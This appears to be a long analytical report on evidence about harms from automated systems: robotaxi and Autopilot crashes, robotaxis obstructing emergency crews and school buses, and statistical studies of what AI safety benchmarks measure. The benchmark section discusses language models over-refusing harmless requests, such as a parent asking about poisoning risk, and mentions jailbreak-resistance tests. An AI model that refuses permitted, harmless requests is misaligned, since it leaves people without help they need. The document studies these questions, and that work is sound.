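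Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They reported in January 2024 that the car had detected a collision but misidentified it as a side impact, so the software directed it to pull out of traffic. If the software had correctly identified a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed put.

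The pull-over routine is an example of what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state that a driverless car should reach when something goes wrong. It was there partly to protect other road users, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had been stopping in the way of emergency crews that summer.

The car thus followed its programmed routine, based on an incorrect assessment of the collision. Cruise had clearly required its cars to detect pedestrians and brake for them, but the car had no effective check that nobody was underneath it before it moved again. The software treated the woman as a pedestrian while she was in front of the car, but nothing in the routine protected her once the software lost track of her.

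Koopman and Widen criticise Cruise for trying to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. The exact sequence was unusual, but engineers did not need to foresee a hit-and-run driver in the next lane to realise that someone hit by a car may end up beneath it. A general rule against moving until the car had located the injured person would have covered this crash and many others. The pair's rule for fire engines is similarly general.

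### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise met with several government agencies the next day. Senior staff already knew about the dragging, but they did not point it out. Quinn Emanuel found that they had intended to rely on a video of the crash to show it, and that connection problems had interfered with playing the video. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging.

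Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, among other things. Because Cruise paid for the report, readers might reasonably be cautious about the finding on intent, but the criticism of Cruise's leaders is more persuasive.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. At the time, it had no formal power to impose anything milder than suspending or revoking a permit. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars the next month. The financial penalties came later:

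| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash and misleading the commission |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The fines total about $2.1 million, and all of them were for what Cruise failed to disclose, not for dragging the woman. This is understandable, because a false report is easier to prove than a negligent design, and regulators can't protect the public if companies leave the worst part out of their reports. Still, the fines would give another company a clearer financial reason to report such a crash fully than to prevent it.

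Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, and General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

### Key Largo, April 2019

Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe near a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. A Tesla Model S ran the junction's stop sign and flashing red light at about 62 mph and crashed into the Tahoe. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Benavides, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

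The car was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the speed. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, in which the driver is always responsible for watching the road and avoiding hazards. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs in 2019, so driving through the junction did not violate Tesla's requirements for it. McGee also had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

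Tesla's design therefore relied on the driver to protect people outside the car. In court, Tesla said that McGee was solely at fault for speeding and looking away from the road, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had intended Autopilot for highways without junctions but let drivers use it elsewhere, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what it could do.

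On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and later that month it asked the trial court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

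The jury's decision to divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla seems more plausible than blaming only one of them. McGee's conduct would have been dangerous in any car, but Tesla had reason to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB found that another Tesla driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also concluded, in a passage that Raji and Dobbe quote, that monitoring the driver's hands on the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". In 2017 the agency recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to detect inattention and alert the driver.

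Koopman and Widen describe the same pattern without naming the company. A manufacturer says it intends drivers to avoid certain situations and collisions themselves, yet the crashes "keep accumulating nonetheless". A warning in the manual can establish who should have been watching, but it doesn't protect someone standing at the roadside if the driver isn't watching. Benavides had no say in the choice of car, and neither did Anna Waters when a Rambler hit hers.

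At trial, each side chooses the experts and documents that help its case, and the jury assigns percentages of fault and sets damages without explaining its reasoning. The verdict does not show which of the victims' arguments persuaded the jurors, or whether a particular change to Autopilot would have saved Benavides. In its Tempe report, by contrast, the NTSB tested specific alternatives, such as leaving Volvo's emergency braking on.

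### What a single crash can establish

A good case report can show how a harm came about, which a crash rate cannot. Investigators learned from the Tempe log that the software detected Herzberg but discarded her past positions each time it changed her label, a finding engineers can act on. If Uber had known only that its fleet had killed one pedestrian, it might have bought better sensors and kept the same fault. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as that a car that works as designed will not hurt anyone.

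A case report cannot show how often such crashes happen. A rate calculated from the Tempe route alone would be biased upward, because the route would be chosen only after someone had died on it. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full lap. One death in that distance is about 160 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but this calculation leaves out Uber's testing on other routes in Tempe and in other cities, as well as testing by other companies.

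Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. No pedestrian was injured in any of the incidents, so they gave no sign of what the software would do when it encountered Herzberg.

Hindsight is harder to correct for than a missing denominator, because once investigators know the outcome, the relevant warnings stand out from everything else that people were dealing with at the time. Managers of Uber's software teams heard about hundreds of problems every week, according to Business Insider, including cars that stopped for tree branches. Suppose one of those cars had braked hard for a shadow and a lorry had hit it from behind. Investigators might then have criticised Uber for not making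 the software wait a second to check whether the hazard was real. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, so that does not show whether the delay was unreasonable at 45 mph.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote or did before the crash. Some of the criticism of Uber easily meets this standard. Uber trained its drivers to prepare for jaywalkers, and its engineers wrote that the car's safety depended on a driver taking over in time. The NTSB made its recommendation on inattentive drivers two years before the Key Largo crash. The evidence of foresight is weaker for Cruise, where the criticism rests more on what a careful engineer should have thought of than on a document showing that someone had.

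Case reports also cover only events serious enough for somebody to investigate. If Herzberg had walked a little faster and the car had passed just behind her, the software would have made the same mistakes. The driver would probably not have looked up, leaving no intervention to log and no crash to investigate.

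## Harm without a crash: blocked fire engines, school buses and stalled fleets

Crash records don't include cases where a driverless car stops in front of an ambulance without touching it. During the first years of driverless service, California's regulators also didn't collect figures on how often robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The best early records come from those who had to deal with the cars, including firefighters, emergency dispatchers and a school district with cameras on its buses.

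### What San Francisco recorded

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, the SFCTA's letter described 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. The unplanned stops seemed to last from minutes to hours.

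The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stalled car, and many who did notice would not have thought to call 911. The reported incidents were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on bus and cycle routes. This may be partly because cars stopped more often in those places, but busy streets also have more witnesses.

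Firefighters kept a separate log of robotaxi incidents, at first on "Unusual Occurrence" forms, which they renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports in June 2023 (Mission Local, 2023). By 8 August they had 55 reports, most written since May. City officials described the main types of incident to the commission that month (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). Robotaxis had blocked fire engines on their way to emergencies, obstructed fire stations, driven into working fire scenes, and hit or nearly hit crews and equipment. In a police recording broadcast in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023), an officer describes a Waymo inching towards a water line that firefighters had just filled.

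The city had also received almost 600 reports of driverless car incidents of all kinds. Nicholson and colleagues said Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded emergency crews, so the city could not compare its reports with the companies' own counts. That September, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin urged NHTSA to collect data on blocked lanes, vehicle retrievals and interference with emergency crews (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). Two years later, the federal crash reporting order still did not require companies to report obstructions or unplanned stops.

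The fire department's count later rose to 74 incidents. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of them (15%), including a collision with a fire engine, happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places for emergency response in the United States. If it accounts for 15% of the city's fire calls, a crew answering a call there was no more likely to find a robotaxi in its way than a crew elsewhere. Its residents would still have borne more of the delays, because they need help more often.

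### How a cautious stop endangers other people

When a driverless car encounters a situation it can't handle, stopping is often the safest response for the car and its passengers, who can usually wait. But if the stopped car blocks an ambulance, it endangers a patient who may be a mile away and whom its sensors cannot detect.

Nicholson and colleagues told the commission that a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, a three-minute delay would leave a fire eight times as large.

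Human drivers also get in the way, but a firefighter can shout or wave at them to move. The city argued that eye contact, gestures and talking in person were much faster than dealing with a robotaxi company's remote staff. An officer directing traffic can't safely leave the intersection to discuss one car by phone.

Waymo told the commission that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city replied that the companies' training did not address the current problems, and asked the companies to improve their cars and remote staff as well.

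By October 2023, the city was sending the companies the locations of active fires electronically, and both companies had reported software improvements. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) said it was too early to know whether these changes would work. The presentation also warned about incidents involving several cars at once and listed power cuts affecting traffic signals as a particular concern.

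### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

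An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 40 a minute. If cars send 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. A tester who watched one car at one dark traffic signal would miss this problem, because that car would get an answer within 30 seconds and drive on.

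The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Dispatchers trying to get cars moved had trouble reaching Waymo, which left one call on hold for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA* reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent text messages about the stranded cars, including one blocking a fire engine.

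The incident count varies by source. The table combines complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line, with official figures. The 311 complaints come from Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, and the official figures come partly from filings to the commission by Waymo and the City and County of San Francisco.

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Events that directly affected the fire department's response | 3 | City and County of San Francisco |
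| Complaints to 311 that day | 20 | Lightsource |
| Dispatchers' calls asking Waymo to move cars | 31 | California State Assembly |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Stops of two minutes or more in which the car needed outside help | 1,593 | Waymo |

There was about one complaint for every 80 stops Waymo logged, even though this was a major incident that much of the city was watching. The proportion could be even lower on an ordinary night.

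The largest number, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, also isn't a count of harms, because a two-minute stop on an empty street may hurt nobody. Waymo said that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of the way. But the stops add up to at least 53 hours, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The DMV's new immobilisation reports would leave out most of these stops because the cars drove on by themselves.

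Waymo apologised at the hearing, but it had earlier attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals. It said it was giving its cars more information about power cuts, training its hotline staff better and deciding which urgent problems to handle first. Since July 2026, state rules have required companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds.

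### School buses

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the school-bus violations began with a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Those signals mean drivers should wait because children may be crossing.

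The first event Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA thought other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Atlanta's schools recorded another six. In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to School Bus Fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company did not pause its service. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

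Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars on 10 December. Five of the 19 Austin violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix.

That explanation cannot account for an incident on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waymo's fix dealt with a fault in the software's priorities, but a human mistake could still lead a car to pass a bus.

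The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents. It added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix.

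This does not necessarily mean violations became more frequent. Suppose there were 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%. Outsiders cannot calculate the real change because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

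Waymo also says that none of the incidents involved a collision. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). The January incident makes this somewhat plausible. Besides the Waymo, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

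### What a fair comparison with human drivers would need

Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make every kind of mistake they describe, including blocking emergency crews. To find out whether robotaxis block crews more often, researchers would need to count the same events for both and divide by the miles each drives. The fire department's log covered only robotaxis and did not include mileage.

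Whether robotaxis block fire engines at a higher rate than human drivers can depend on how many miles the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers blocked San Francisco's fire engines 2,000 times over a period in which robotaxis did so 55 times. If robotaxis drove 1% of the city's miles, human drivers would have caused about 20 incidents over the same distance, so the robotaxis' rate would be almost three times the human rate. If robotaxis drove 5%, human drivers would have caused about 105, so the robotaxis' rate would be about half the human rate.

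For school buses, a better denominator is the number of times a vehicle meets a bus loading or unloading. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded vehicles passing its stop arms, whether or not a human was driving. If the district also counted the vehicles that stopped and waited, it could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same streets at the same times. These recordings are also better evidence than complaints because they do not depend on a passer-by deciding to call.

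For blocked roads, researchers would also need to know how long each vehicle stayed in the way and whether an emergency crew was waiting. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes letting companies expand only if they meet limits on crashes, obstructions of emergency crews, unplanned stops and retrievals, measured over a set number of miles. The authority demonstrated the idea with made-up data because the available reports were inadequate. Since January 2025, the commission has required companies to report stoppages and the obstructions they cause, but the authority found that the first public versions of these reports were heavily redacted.

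A good average could hide the danger of many cars failing together. The 1,593 stops during the power cut all happened in one city on one day, when its emergency services were already under strain. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive about 104 million miles in a year, and averaged over that distance the stops come to only one every 65,000 miles. Human drivers also struggle at dark signals, but they don't all wait for answers from the same control room.

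None of these records establishes how many people the delays injured. Koopman and Widen say that no one had definitively shown that the incidents in the fire department's log harmed anyone, and the published accounts of the power cut do not give the outcome for the patient whose ambulance arrived late. To establish that a delay injured someone, investigators would have to connect the dispatch record to the patient's medical record, then estimate how the patient would have fared if the ambulance had arrived on time. A firefighter's report on a blocked engine isn't enough to do this. The lack of proven injuries is therefore only weak evidence that the delays were harmless.

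## Statistical studies of what AI safety benchmarks measure

When a language model helps someone write a scam email, there is no equivalent of a crash report, and the person who loses money may never learn that a model was involved. Much of the published evidence on the safety of these models comes from benchmarks instead. Researchers have run dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks and compared the results statistically to test whether the scores have construct validity, meaning that they measure the property the benchmark is named for.

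### How a benchmark produces a score

In most safety benchmarks, a model answers a set of prompts that researchers have collected, such as requests for help with fraud. A scorer, often another language model with a written rubric, judges each answer. The benchmark score is usually the share of answers that the scorer counts as safe.

The scorer affects the result at least as much as the prompts do. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They collected answers from 13 open models to each set of prompts, then had each benchmark's scorer judge all the answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any answer to a forbidden prompt as unsafe, labeled 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires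 specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of those answers unsafe.

Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by about 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for changing the prompts. This difference is only suggestive, because it held for just eight of the 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks under every combination of scorer and prompts, but those in the middle moved a lot. One model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places.

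A score can also depend on software around the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores entirely because the companies' filters blocked the prompts before the models received them. A filter can protect a potential victim as well as a refusal can, but only where the filter is running. The perfect scores don't show how either model would respond without one.

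### Safetywashing and the capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

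To measure capability, they built a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They built separate tables for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

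They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. In other words, models that did well on one of these benchmarks tended to do well on the rest. If B is the rescaled table and w holds the weights, the capability score of model i is

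capability score of i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. They compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table shows how this works for four imaginary models, with two capability tests and two safety tests.

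| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.47 | 31 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.09 | 38 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.57 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 1.98 | 52 | 80 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so model A's score of 20 standardises to −1.34. Its knowledge score standardises to −0.73. Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component weights each by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.73) = −1.47.

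If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For refusal, Σd² is 10 and ρ is 0.

Suppose the company replaces model B with model D. The truthfulness score rises from 38 to 52, so the company could announce a safer model even if it had only trained a larger one. The refusal score falls from 90 to 80, which would not support that announcement.

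Four models are far too few for a real study. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a ranking chosen at random has a one in six chance of correlating that strongly.

### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

The table gives some of the results for the chat models, with correlations as percentages. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low.

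| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Reading tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 28.5%, 33.2% |
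| Social bias, with too little information to answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals | Three kinds of attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −87.5% to −81.1% |

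MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match such preferences. People generally prefer competent answers, so the correlation between these scores and capability is unsurprising. Only users vote in Chatbot Arena, so other people whom an answer might hurt have no say. The results fit Khlaaf's argument that doing what people intend is different from preventing harm.

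The individual correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 62.1% would run from about 31% to 81%. For the jailbreak benchmark with a correlation of −31.4%, it would run from about −63% to 8%, so the true relationship could be close to zero. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models came from the same few families.

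The formula for the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, explains why more accurate models tend to score better on it. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no gap, but scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model scores better, despite being overconfident, because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 20.1% when they measured the confidence gap alone.

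The negative correlation for WMDP should also be interpreted carefully. The benchmark tests dangerous knowledge and gives a higher safety score to models that know less, so it is a capability test with the scoring reversed. Ren and colleagues reasonably say that a developer can't improve this score just by building a more capable model, but the score still mostly reflects capability.

These models were from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found some of the same pattern in newer ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Scores on several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for bias and ethics, correlated more strongly with capability than with each other.

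One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not separate the two. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open models by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, puts BBQ's correlation with general reasoning at 0.85 and with safety at −0.06. Yet according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

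Scores on some safety tests do not track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating in Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They also found that researchers could not reliably predict which ones by intuition, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

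### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores don't show which prompts produce them. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how each question behaves as well as how well each test-taker does. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Their formula for the chance that a model passes a prompt is

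P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance changes as θ moves away from b. "Ability" means only the tendency to give whatever response the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal, a true statement or a helpful answer.

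Suppose one model has an ability of 1 and another has −1, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. If the prompt's discrimination is 1, the models pass with probabilities of 73% and 27%. If its discrimination is 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%, so a single answer gives much more information about which model is which. A prompt with a difficulty of −4 and a discrimination of 1 is nearly useless for comparing the models, because they pass it 99% and 95% of the time.

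Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying tendencies that would explain why some abilities rise and fall together. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If the benchmarks all measured one property called safety, a single factor should have explained much more of the variance.

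The table shows the three factors, with the names the researchers gave them. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests in some form, but they do not all belong to the same factor.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark judges answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
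| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

The three factors match the judging methods in the last column exactly, so AdvBench and Health-ORSC may be grouped together partly because both are scored by searching for particular strings of text. Desai and colleagues found, in a different set of benchmarks, that a shared scoring format predicted similar results better than a shared subject did. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names are summaries and that the data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The conclusion that one factor is not enough is much safer, since every test they ran supported it.

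### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found the same negative relationship between benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal.

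Unnecessary refusals can hurt people too. For example, a parent might ask how much of a cleaning product is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some. A very strict model might treat this as a request for help poisoning someone and refuse to answer. Any harm would fall on the child, who never used the model.

An average can hide this trade-off. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones, and a permissive model refuses 60% and answers 75%. Both average 67.5%. The strict model leaves more people without help they need, while the permissive model gives more help to people who want to harm others. An evaluator who publishes only the average gives the two failure rates equal weight, perhaps without noticing.

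A combined benchmark score can be statistically consistent and still reward the wrong behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so that all three measured strictness. The average correlation between the three rose from −0.18 to 0.78. The ranking of models from a well-chosen set of 25 prompts then had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79. The reversed average measures strictness consistently, but a model that refused every request would rank first.

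The trade-off describes how existing models differ from each other and isn't inevitable. A model that was better at telling the two kinds of request apart could improve on both. To reward that, a benchmark has to penalise both kinds of mistake.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a benchmark whose main score did this badly. R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and has it say which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

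F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the R-Judge benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe records as safe, yet its F1 was only 0.012 above the program's. Wang and colleagues point out that the program would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records.

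### The HELM Safety audit

HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, averages each model's results on five benchmarks into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited the leaderboard's results for 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). They looked for evidence of a single underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests, which four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure.

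Three of the four benchmarks were saturated. Nearly every model passed nearly every prompt, and average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. These benchmarks might still identify an unusually bad model, but they could do little to distinguish the models on the leaderboard. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, left enough variation to analyse.

HarmBench contains three types of prompt. The audit covered 199 standard prompts, which make a harmful request directly, 99 contextual prompts, which place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright prompts, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics. Two language models graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both models gave it full marks.

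To test whether one ability could explain the results, they hid a fifth of the results, fitted item response models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result.

The best model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright prompts. The improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct result from 72% to 77%. The three-ability model did better in all five random splits of the data. A model with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, did about as well as the three-ability model, with a log-loss of 0.255. The audit therefore shows that one ability is too few, but not how many there are.

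Most of the separation came from the copyright prompts. Models' abilities on standard and contextual prompts had a correlation of 0.785, while their abilities on copyright prompts had correlations of 0.451 and 0.603 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model recites a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the words in training. When they repeated the test without these prompts, splitting standard from contextual requests reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. HarmBench may therefore come fairly close to measuring one tendency if the copyright prompts are left out. Ai2's analysis supports this, as the standard and contextual prompts aligned with safety much more than the copyright prompts did.

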